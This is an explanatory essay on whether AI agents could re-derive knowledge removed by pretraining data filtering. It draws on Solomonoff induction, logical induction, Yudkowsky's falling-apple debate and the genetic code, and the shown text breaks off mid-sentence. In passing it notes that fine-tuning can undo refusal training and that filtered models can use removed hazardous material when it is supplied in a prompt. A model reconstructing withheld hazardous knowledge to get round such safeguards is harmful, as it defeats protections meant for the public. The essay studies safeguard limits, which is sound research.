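# Can capable agents infer unobserved domain knowledge from first principles and simulation?

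## What does it mean to infer knowledge one was never taught?

To infer a fact from first principles is to derive it from general laws and definitions, without having observed it or read about it. Urbain Le Verrier came close to doing this in 1846, when he used Newton's laws and small irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Observers in Berlin then found Neptune within a degree of that position. His calculation also depended on decades of other people's measurements of Uranus, so he did not derive the position from the laws alone.

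How far such reasoning can go matters because some safety measures depend on an AI system not knowing something. In pretraining data filtering, developers remove text on a hazardous subject before they train a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) studied this as a safeguard for models that anyone can download and modify. Training such a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection, since a user can undo that training, often within a few hundred steps. If the model never learned the subject, the user can extract much less hazardous knowledge from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda discussed by scientists from 13 countries, includes tools for such filtering among its priorities.

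The worry is that a capable model could work out what the filter removed. When *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* summarised the results on an online forum, one reader replied that a model might rebuild the missing subject from general physics and chemistry, and that the only way to prevent this would be to cripple either that knowledge or the model's ability to reason. Another reader thought that a model that stays ignorant so easily cannot be very smart. Both replies concern the re-derivation of withheld knowledge, in which an agent uses what it still knows or can compute to work out a subject that somebody deliberately left out of its training data.

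### How a language model gets its knowledge

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that, as in other deep learning, an algorithm responds to the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections in its neural network, to improve its performance. Storing the capital of France helps the network predict text about France, so the fact ends up in the weights without anyone entering it by hand. *LMEnt* (2025) traced one model's knowledge through pretraining and found that the model learned facts in its first 20,000 training steps, went on learning some and forgetting others, and learned the largest share in its last 20,000 steps.

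Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, can add more knowledge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and taught them to eight small and medium-sized models by training on ten rewordings of each. Fine-tuning can also help a model retrieve facts it already learned in pretraining. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, proved for a very simple kind of model that fine-tuning on questions and answers about some facts can make other pretraining facts retrievable, even if they weren't in the fine-tuning data. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, because the model may have stored the fact in its weights without yet being able to retrieve it.

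The remaining route is the prompt. A user can paste in a textbook chapter, or a search tool can fetch one, and the model can use it at once with no change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the material that the filter had removed when it was supplied this way.

A model may still state a fact it got by none of these routes, if it works the fact out. Current systems can do more of this than earlier ones could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science to systems that use extra computing power for intermediate steps before they answer.

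### Laws, consequences and accidents

Whether an agent can work something out depends on why it does not know it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire and runs a program you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss you did not see. You might also be unsure because you have not worked out what the program does, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking can tell you about the digit, but not how the coin landed. If you did not know which program was running, that would be a third reason to be unsure of the output.

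Not knowing the program corresponds to not knowing the laws of nature. Enough examples of inputs and outputs will narrow down the program, and since laws of nature hold everywhere, the examples can come from almost anywhere. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, can be observed in both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit. The minimum number of examples needed is a question for the theory of ideal prediction, especially Solomonoff induction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity.

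An agent that has a program but hasn't run it faces logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from things one already knows. Computation resolves this uncertainty, but ordinary probability theory can't represent it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit gives the claim a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that learns to do this for late digits of π, provided they are hard to predict. An agent can be similarly uncertain about what physics implies. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it might know the true laws and the exact starting state of its universe and still be able to infer the consequences only very roughly.

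The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much computation alone can settle. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues used it as a standard example of a statement with plenty of evidence but no proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. It required no new observations of the world because it followed from axioms already in textbooks.

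Not having seen the coin corresponds to ignorance of a contingent fact, one that the laws of nature leave open. Such a fact can be learned only by observing the thing itself or some trace it left, including another person's record. For example, when Davidson and colleagues asked leading models from Google and OpenAI for the winning numbers of the Mega Millions draws from 2002 to 2024, the models were not fully reliable for any year. They did much better on widely published stock prices because more had been written about those prices. A better reasoner would do no better on the lottery if it had the same records.

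Observation can often replace computation, but computation cannot replace observing the coin. You can look up the digit of π, or measure a quantity that would take a century to calculate. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues similarly that there are limits to what even unlimited thinking could work out, and gives the behaviour of the human brain as an example of something any intelligence could predict only to a limited extent.

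### Three test facts

Most real questions mix these kinds of ignorance, so it helps to have a few fixed examples. The energy levels of hydrogen are the easiest. A hydrogen atom is one electron bound to one proton, and quantum mechanics allows the electron only certain energies, given very nearly by

E = −13.6 / n² electronvolts, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The 13.6 comes from theory rather than from fitting data. It equals me⁴/(8ε₀²h²), where m and e are the electron's mass and charge, h is Planck's constant and ε₀ measures the strength of electric forces in a vacuum. Experimenters can determine all four without handling hydrogen. An electron that drops from n = 3 to n = 2 gives off 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts, which is red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Someone who knows the theory and the constants can therefore predict the colour of glowing hydrogen with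 a short calculation.

The folded shape of a given protein is harder to infer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically hundreds of them, and in water most such chains fold into a particular shape that the sequence largely determines. Physics fixes that shape, with some exceptions, since certain proteins need help from others to fold and some have no single shape. But computing it can take an enormous number of steps. If each of 100 links could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Neither a real protein nor a simulation has to go through them one by one, but a simulation that moves every atom in steps of two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) still needs 500 billion steps to cover a single millisecond. Somebody also has to supply the sequence, because physics may determine how a given chain folds, but which chains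 living things make depends on evolutionary history.

The genetic code looks much harder to derive than either. DNA has four chemical letters, and cells read genes in triplets of these letters. Each of the 64 triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". If any triplet could have had any of those 21 meanings, there would be 21⁶⁴ possible tables, about 4 × 10⁸⁴. Life on Earth uses one of them, with small variations. Biologists disagree about how far chemistry favoured that table and how far it was an accident that later life could not undo. To the extent that it was an accident, an agent could know all of physics and have unlimited computing power and still not know the code. Yet picking one table out of 21⁶⁴ takes only about 281 bits, roughly the size of 35 characters of plain text.

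### Where the agent starts

People who argue about what a capable agent could infer often have different agents in mind. The most extreme agent has only raw sensor data, such as a camera feed. It doesn't know the laws of physics or their consequences, and it knows almost none of the contingent facts about the world. An example is the thought experiment in which a mind works out gravity from a few frames of video. A language model is never in this position, because its training text already contains the physics.

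An agent that knew all of physics but no biology could routinely work out the properties of hydrogen. Predicting how a protein folds would be a computing problem, if the agent were given the protein's sequence. But it could not derive the genetic code to the extent that the code is an accident. The agent might infer that anything that copies itself and builds proteins needs some such code, but it could not infer which one from that alone.

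An agent that knows every science except genetics is far better off, because it can draw on organic chemistry, the measured properties of amino acids, statistics, and the history of how people solved other problems. It could probably design experiments to reveal the genetic code, as biologists did in the 1960s. But without a laboratory or someone willing to run the experiments, it still would not have the codon table.

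The case is different if the filter missed something. Suppose a pharmacology article that passed the filter prints the gene for human insulin beside the amino acid sequence it encodes. An agent could align the two and read off much of the genetic code, and a few more such pairs would complete it. This takes some cleverness, but it is closer to reading than to deriving. One of the replies to O'Brien suggested that general text may hold "shadows" of the removed subject. Real filters do let single mentions through. The one that O'Brien and colleagues built passed any document with fewer than two blocklisted terms, and documents it cleared without further review made up more than 90% of the pretraining collection.

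*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a model can derive a result or only recover it from traces of what it was taught. The experimenter removes a known result from a trained model along with its "forget-closure", meaning every paraphrase of the result, every lemma that leads to it and every chain of facts from which the model could piece it together. The model then gets only basic axioms and tools and has to produce the result again in a form that a machine can check. One suggested target is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast method for finding a string of letters inside a longer text. The paper includes no experiments. The axioms must also imply the result for a derivation to be possible, so the experimenter has to decide where the closure ends and the permitted starting point begins, and that choice affects how impressive a success would be.

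### Having an idea, believing it and acting on it

"Could the agent work it out?" can also mean several things. An agent may come up with the right hypothesis, give it a high probability, or know it well enough to act on. In the theory of ideal prediction, coming up with the hypothesis takes no work, because the ideal reasoner starts with every computable hypothesis and only has to weigh them. *Embedded Agency* points out that real agents have to be able to think of new possibilities. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested this with the number zero. Language models the size of GPT-2, a system from 2019, failed to arrive at the concept unaided, whether or not they had been pretrained on language. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and language pretraining roughly halved the number they needed. Results from such small models are weak evidence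 about what the leading systems of 2026 can invent, but they show that a good command of language does not automatically produce a missing concept.

Recognising a right answer is usually easier than producing one. Davidson and colleagues found that, for part of their training on the invented facts, models could reliably confirm a fact that they could not yet state. If the same holds for knowledge an agent has to work out, a person who supplies candidate answers could get more of that knowledge from the agent than it would produce alone. This is far from certain, since these models had read the facts in training and did not have to derive them. Confirming an answer also does not always amount to believing it. After the researchers retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, they stated the new answer but still confirmed both the new one and the old.

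Listing the correct genetic code is very different from having reason to believe it. Any agent can write a program that lists all 21⁶⁴ possible tables, including the true one, but without evidence it has no more reason to believe that table than a vast number of others. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was widely believed long before anyone had a proof. Riemann proposed it in 1859, most mathematicians came to think it true, and many proved theorems that hold if it is. Even the proof did not bring full understanding. Alpöge presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to words quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

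How sure an agent must be before it acts depends on the stakes. If acting on a hypothesis gains G when it is true and loses L when it is false, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing, then acting is better on average once the probability exceeds L/(G + L). This threshold is one half when the stakes are equal, and 99% when a mistake loses 99 times what success gains. The threshold is lower when the agent can easily retry, because little is lost in a failed attempt and the agent gains an observation. The detail of the knowledge matters as well as its probability. A chemist with a rough idea of a protein's shape can choose which of a thousand molecules to test first. To choose one molecule and be confident without any tests that it will bind, the chemist would need to know the positions of the atoms to within a fraction of a nanometre, and a good deal about how they move.

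## How much could an ideal reasoner learn from very little data?

The thought experiment about working out gravity from a few frames of video comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. It is set in a world like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the talent of an Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change, one each second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People treat the sequence as a string of bits and try to work out what it means.

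They soon notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are nearly alike and that the message roughly repeats after 16,384 bits. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the bits seem to form a grid 512 cells wide, with 32 bits in each cell. The flickering stops after 256 rows, or 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which is about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. After years of work, two theories remain. Either the grid is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another, or it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, people show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

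Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits already fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects, and look nothing like what the leading automata would produce next. The physicists can now estimate velocities. A decade after that, a third grid lets them estimate accelerations, and they have to make major revisions to their laws of motion. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

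Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence reasoning this way, watching an apple fall through a webcam, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's mechanics higher. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

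Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the probability an agent has spread over its hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis firmly predicts a 0 or a 1, and those that predict a 1 hold a share p of the probability. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the share 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates the share p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. An agent also learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across all the worlds the agent considers possible. The first grid has far more than the 281 bits needed to pick out one genetic code, but it is no help unless something in it depends on the code.

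### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) leads up to it with a simpler learner. This learner starts with N hypotheses, one of which is right, and each hypothesis predicts every bit of a sequence. For each bit, the learner goes with the majority prediction of the remaining hypotheses, then discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. If the hypotheses were the 21⁶⁴ possible genetic codes, it would make at most 281 mistakes.

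Solomonoff induction gives a vote to every program that a universal computer, one able to imitate any other, could run. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of data x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, apart from those that only add unused bits to the end of another. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the reasoner divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x), with a small correction for programs that never produce another bit. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the data so far, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

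Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives a limit on how wrong such predictions can be. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true process, which may involve chance. For each bit, take the probability that the reasoner gives to a 1, subtract the true probability and square the difference. However long the sequence, the expected total of these squares is at most about

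(ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.347 K.

Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, states the same bound up to an additive constant.

For a process with K = 1,000, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. Giving 50% to something certain adds 0.25 to that total, so a reasoner can expect to do this at most about 1,390 times, even if the sequence never ends. It can expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times, which is less than 1% of the number of bits in Yudkowsky's first grid. The bound covers only errors from not knowing the process, so chance events such as coin tosses remain unpredictable.

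### What the bound leaves open

For a video, the true process includes the camera, the apple and the light as well as the laws of physics. In an online debate about the falling apple, one commenter guessed that general relativity or quantum theory would take less than a kilobyte of code. Another replied that most of the program would have to describe how the physical world produces those particular pixels. If K is a million, the bound allows the reasoner to assign 50% to something certain about 1.4 million times, which is a third of the number of bits in the first grid. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the message is short and the scene is complicated.

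The bound also concerns predictions, and a reasoner can predict well without finding the true law. If two hypotheses always make the same predictions, no amount of data will change their relative weights, so the reasoner may never settle on the true one. Hutter adds that in general one cannot know when the remaining errors will come. They may come all at once when the subject changes. Solomonoff imagines asking a system about algebra until it makes few mistakes, and then about linguistics. The mistakes return because a program that answers questions on both subjects is much longer than one for algebra alone, so K is larger.

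A related bound applies when a subject is withheld from an agent. Once the agent has seen some data, the bound on its future errors depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the process given that data as input. If the missing subject follows from physics the agent already knows, this program can be very short, even if it takes a long time to run. If the subject includes accidents that don't follow from that physics, the program has to contain them, which makes it longer.

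Program length also depends on the choice of computer. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string that so far contains only zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program that fits it prints zeros forever. But someone could design a universal computer on which printing ten zeros and then ones takes less code, and a reasoner that used this computer could expect a 1 next. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer that all such reasoners converge as the data grows. If one computer can imitate another with a translator of c bits, K rises by at most c and the bound by at most 0.347c. These guarantees help little when data is scarce, because the choice of computer matters most then.

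Solomonoff treats the choice of computer as a way to build in prior knowledge. A researcher can give the computer short names for useful concepts, which shortens the programs that use them.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it assumes unlimited computation and no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce more output. Computable approximations exist, but Neth points out that they do not always converge with one another. A defender therefore can't appeal both to convergence to answer the first problem and to approximations to answer the second.

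### The falling apple

In April 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long reply to Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. Titotal takes the claim to mean that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after seeing three frames, and general relativity a decent probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, since he only puts general relativity among the hypotheses under consideration. But titotal wants to know what an agent could deduce and use, not just whether it could produce the equations, which random typing could also do.

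According to the reply, the first few frames would indeed be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the middle of the red patch shifts more than its edges, and an agent could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could reveal acceleration. Returns then diminish quickly. Once the agent has inferred from 20 frames that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. More pixels don't necessarily help either. With the lens cap on in a dark room, a 400-megapixel camera records little more information than a toy camera.

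Constant acceleration has many possible explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert the same pull on everything, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Even if an agent guessed that masses attract each other, it would still have to find out how the attraction changes with distance. Under Newton's inverse-square law, the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop, far too little for a webcam to detect.

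The apples' attraction to each other is also invisible. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. This is roughly ten times the figure in titotal's post, but the argument still holds. During a one-second fall, each apple would move towards the other by about an eighth of the width of a hydrogen atom. A gentle breeze would push an apple billions of times as hard as the other apple's gravity. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

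Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to get, because the two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by only around one part in a billion. Astronomers could tell them apart because Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (the post gives 38; an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). They also tested the theories with starlight that passes close to the Sun, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds. A webcam pointed at an apple would record neither effect.

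In the post, titotal also shows a picture of an apple and one of grass, and invites readers to think about how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. titotal later reveals that both are computer graphics, and that the code behind them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An agent with only the pictures would have to seriously consider that its whole world might be a simulation with much simpler laws.

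### Replies to titotal

Some commenters thought titotal had made Newton's theory look too simple. One pointed out that an agent that had somehow inferred an inverse-square attraction would have no evidence for Newton over Einstein, since both theories predict it at everyday scales. Einstein's equations are also short for a reasoner comfortable with the mathematics of curved spaces. This commenter did not defend the claim about three frames. titotal agreed that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant, but an agent with three frames would know none of this.

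Others argued that even one frame could reveal a good deal. In an earlier discussion, one reader had described how a patient programmer who knew mathematics but no physics might analyse an image. The numbers in an uncompressed image nearly repeat from one row to the next, which suggests a grid. A program that traces rays through a three-dimensional scene might then describe the grid more briefly than one that paints flat shapes. Coloured fringes at the edges of objects could help reveal the shape of the lens and suggest that the three colour channels measure the same thing at different frequencies. In sunlight, the channels' relative brightness might fit the spectrum of a hot, glowing body, which physicists could not explain without the first ideas of quantum theory.

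Critics of this proposal replied that its author already knew what conclusion the reasoning had to reach. Most real image files are compressed and look nothing like a grid, and an agent that has never seen an apple doesn't know what its edges should look like. titotal objected to a similar suggestion on the grounds that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three colour channels.

One commenter was not convinced by the rendered pictures either, and answered that someone must have made them, so an ideal reasoner could ask which laws of physics allow beings who would draw an apple. In a more extreme version of this idea, from Yudkowsky's story, a reasoner with infinite computing power simulates every simple universe and looks for Earths whose stars flicker in the observed order.

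Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power the agent has. If the agent is a perfect Solomonoff reasoner, Yudkowsky's claim is almost trivial, because the agent gives every computable theory some weight before it sees the first frame. For a machine someone could build, titotal has the better argument. The frames contain almost no evidence favouring general relativity over its rivals, so the machine would have no good reason to act on that theory.

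### Decoding real files

*Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) tested a small version of Yudkowsky's story by giving readers of an online forum a binary file and two weeks to describe the process that generated it. They took two days. They noticed that the file made sense as 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format, and that some of the numbers were half of earlier ones. One reader then found the full rule, which takes two numbers x and y from a queue and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end, or halves a number that has grown too large. A short program based on this rule reproduced the file exactly.

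In *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy. The number format was familiar, and the file recorded every step of the process, whereas scientists usually have a few measurements of a much larger system. A sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Even a short program can be hard to find when each guess takes that long to test, and the sequel's author expected the puzzle to be extremely hard to solve.

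Another contest used a file containing a noisy photograph of a bismuth crystal. Participants learned a lot about the file format, and found the image, the error-checking bits and the range of the noise, but they learned almost nothing about crystals. They got their best compression from general-purpose software, and one of them judged that a three-dimensional model of the crystal would take up more space than it saved for a single picture.

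### Reasoners with limited computing power

A physical agent needs computation to test each hypothesis and work out its consequences, and calculating the behaviour of even a modest molecule from quantum mechanics can take a lot of it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines how much structure an agent can find in data with a given computing budget. It uses the program that gives the shortest total description of the data while running within that budget. The program's length is the "epiplexity", or visible structure, and the other bits needed to complete the description count as random. Encrypted text is an extreme example because it looks like noise to an agent that lacks the key and cannot search for it, even though a short program and a key may have produced it.

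Limited agents can save effort by building on what they already know. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a learner with limited resources has to build up its inductive bias (its tendency to favour some hypotheses over others) over time. Einstein benefited from this when he used geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier. A language model gets much of its inductive bias from its training text.

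Logical induction is a theory of how an agent should reason under logical uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The agent's probabilities are the prices, so a probability of 50% means it will buy or sell at 50 cents. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it over time.

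This requirement forces the agent to notice patterns. Suppose it prices every statement of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, although only about one in ten appears to be true. A trader who keeps selling at that price will pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average gain of about 40 cents per share. To stop the losses, the agent must move its prices for later digits close to 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined strategy cannot exploit it.

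Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an agent learns patterns in which statements are true or false, often long before it could check the statements one by one, if those patterns are easy enough to compute. It could use cases it had already worked out to form reasonable expectations about what physics implies for a new material, and do full calculations only for the cases it was unsure about. But the theorems describe long-run behavior and don't give a useful limit on how long the agent would take to reach a good estimate for any particular question. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

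## Which facts follow from physical law, and which are accidents of history?

The laws of physics leave many facts open because they describe how one state of the world leads to the next but don't specify the first state. Newton's laws apply equally well to a star with two planets and a star with eight. In standard quantum mechanics, even a complete starting state doesn't determine every later event, since the theory gives only probabilities for some events, such as when a radioactive atom decays.

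Biology is full of historical accidents because organisms inherit them. A salt crystal that forms today has the same structure as one that formed a billion years ago because physics determines that structure each time. A gene, however, has its sequence mainly because an ancestor's gene had nearly the same one. A chance change to one letter can spread and then persist for as long as the lineage does.

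### An attempt to deduce the genetic code

In the mid-1950s, biologists knew that proteins contain about 20 kinds of amino acid and suspected that DNA or RNA determined their order, but nobody knew the code. Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, tried to derive the number 20 by argument alone. The four bases make only 16 pairs, too few for 20 amino acids, so they considered triplets. Because there are 64 triplets, they had to explain why so many would go unused.

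They noticed that a cell that started reading one letter too late would read entirely different triplets. They thought the code might prevent this by giving no meaning to any out-of-step triplet. AAA then can't have a meaning, because AAAAAA looks the same from every starting point. The same is true of the other three triplets of identical letters. The remaining 60 form 20 groups of three, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, in which moving the first letter to the end turns one triplet into the next. At most one triplet in each group can have a meaning, since ABCABC contains the other two out of step. The code can therefore have at most 20 meaningful triplets, and the researchers found a set of 20 that works.

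The theory was wrong. *Deciphering the genetic code* (Nirenberg, 2004) describes a 1961 experiment in which Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of the letter U (which RNA uses where DNA has T) to an extract of bacteria. The extract produced chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, so UUU stands for phenylalanine. The 1956 scheme had given UUU no meaning. Cells avoid misreading in a simpler way, by starting at a particular point and moving along three letters at a time. Crick and colleagues had mentioned this possibility, but had no evidence for or against it and chose to develop the other one. They opened their paper with Francis Bacon's warning that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument", and were cautious about their result.

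### The frozen accident

Once experiments had filled in most of the genetic code table, Crick (1968), in *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, compared two explanations for why all organisms seemed to share it. According to the stereochemical theory, each amino acid physically fits its triplets. If that were true, an agent with enough computing power could derive the table from chemistry. According to the frozen accident theory, the assignments could have been different, but they became fixed once cells depended on many complicated proteins. Changing the meaning of one triplet would then have altered many proteins at once and probably killed the organism.

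Crick thought that most amino acids were unlikely to fit their triplets physically, but he wanted experimenters to keep looking. They have since found little evidence of such a fit. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, counts only five amino acids with a statistically significant attraction to their own triplets or to the matching triplets on the RNA molecules that carry them. The positive results also involve complex amino acids that probably weren't available when the code began.

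Still, the table is far from random. Triplets that differ by one letter often stand for the same amino acid or for similar ones, and every triplet with U in the middle stands for an amino acid that repels water. Crick could explain this without any physical fit between triplets and amino acids. Suppose the early code had only a few amino acids, each with many triplets. A new amino acid that took over some of those triplets would do the least damage to existing proteins if it resembled the old one. After many such steps, similar amino acids would have similar triplets, even if the first assignments were due to chance. Crick admitted that the theory was "too accommodating", since it could loosely explain anything.

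*The origin of the genetic code is encrypted* (2026) also attributes the code to a similar mixture of chance and selection, based on a family tree of the RNA molecules that match triplets to amino acids. It suggests that the last amino acids to join the code were assigned to whichever triplets were still free.

### How much of the code could an agent predict?

An agent might predict part of the genetic code if natural selection favoured codes in which misreading a letter does little harm. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, tested how well the real code limits such harm. They kept its groups of triplets and its stop signals in place, and shuffled the 20 amino acids among the groups a million times. For each shuffled code, they made every possible one-letter change to each triplet and averaged the squared change in the amino acid's polar requirement, a measure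 related to how readily it mixes with water. With all errors weighted equally, 114 of the million codes did better than the real one. When they weighted the errors to match the mistakes cells tend to make in translation, only one did better.

Their shuffling could reach only about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes. Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023), in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, kept the stop signals in place but otherwise let almost any triplet stand for any amino acid. This allows about 10⁷⁹ codes. They estimated that only one in 10²⁰ of these tolerates errors better than the real code, which still leaves about 10⁵⁹ better codes.

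We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much an agent could deduce. If the stop signals are already known, picking one code out of 10⁷⁹ takes about 262 bits, slightly fewer than the 281 for a full table. An agent that somehow knew how well the real code tolerates errors could narrow the choice by a factor of 10²⁰, which is worth about 66 bits, or a quarter of what it needs. It would still lack the other 196 bits.

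The agent also couldn't just calculate the best possible code and assume that life uses it. Koonin puts the real code roughly halfway between an average random code and the top of the nearest peak, where no small change would improve it further. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, put it closer to an optimum, but their result depends heavily on how they score errors. If the penalty is proportional to the change in polar requirement, the real code is at a peak once one common kind of third-letter error is about 4.2 times as likely as the other kind. If the penalty is the square of the change, the ratio has to be about 214. They prefer the first penalty because it makes the real code an optimum at realistic error rates, but an agent that had never seen the code would not have that reason.

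Selection for error tolerance may not even have shaped the code. Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, built ten altered codes in a cell-free system and used them to make three proteins from randomly mutated genes. The mutations did about as much damage under every code. However, the altered codes covered only part of the possible range of error tolerance, and effects too small to detect in one protein could still matter over many generations. If the code's error tolerance is mostly a by-product of how it grew, as Crick's account implies, an agent would need to know another historical fact, the order in which amino acids joined the code.

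### Cheap to learn

An agent could get the missing bits by lining up genes with their proteins, as in the insulin example, and it would not need many pairs. If the 61 triplets that stand for amino acids were equally common, a random sequence would need about 290 triplets on average to include them all, and many proteins are longer than that. Real genes use some triplets rarely, so an agent would probably need several genes. It would also need several to see all three stop signals, because each gene normally ends with only one.

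Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have a small genome of their own. *A different genetic code in human mitochondria* (1979) compared one human mitochondrial gene with the corresponding protein from beef heart and found that UGA, normally a stop signal, stands for the amino acid tryptophan in mitochondria. This single comparison was enough to reveal an exception that someone deriving the standard code from an elegant principle would have missed.

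Molecular handedness involves even less information. All but one of the 20 standard amino acids can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and cells build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. An agent might deduce that life would settle on one form, because chains that mix the two at random don't fold reliably. But chemistry works almost identically for both, and scientists disagree about whether a slight bias or pure luck decided between them. If it was luck, the agent can't work out which form life uses by reasoning alone, even though it lacks only one bit of information.

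A genome contains far more information. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify. *Sequence and organization of the human mitochondrial genome* (Anderson, Bankier and colleagues, 1981) reported a sequence of 16,569 letter pairs, or 33,138 bits, which is about four kilobytes. The main human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or roughly 775 megabytes. These are upper limits, because DNA contains repeats and many sequences would not produce a living person. Unlike a randomly chosen password, a person's genome would take much less information to specify if the agent already had another person's, because two people differ at only about one letter in a thousand.

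### Why history cannot be recomputed

An agent might hope to avoid observation by simulating the whole history of life from the early Earth. It would need to know the starting state, and in a chaotic system small errors in that state grow exponentially. If an error starts at size δ₀, after a time t it has grown to about

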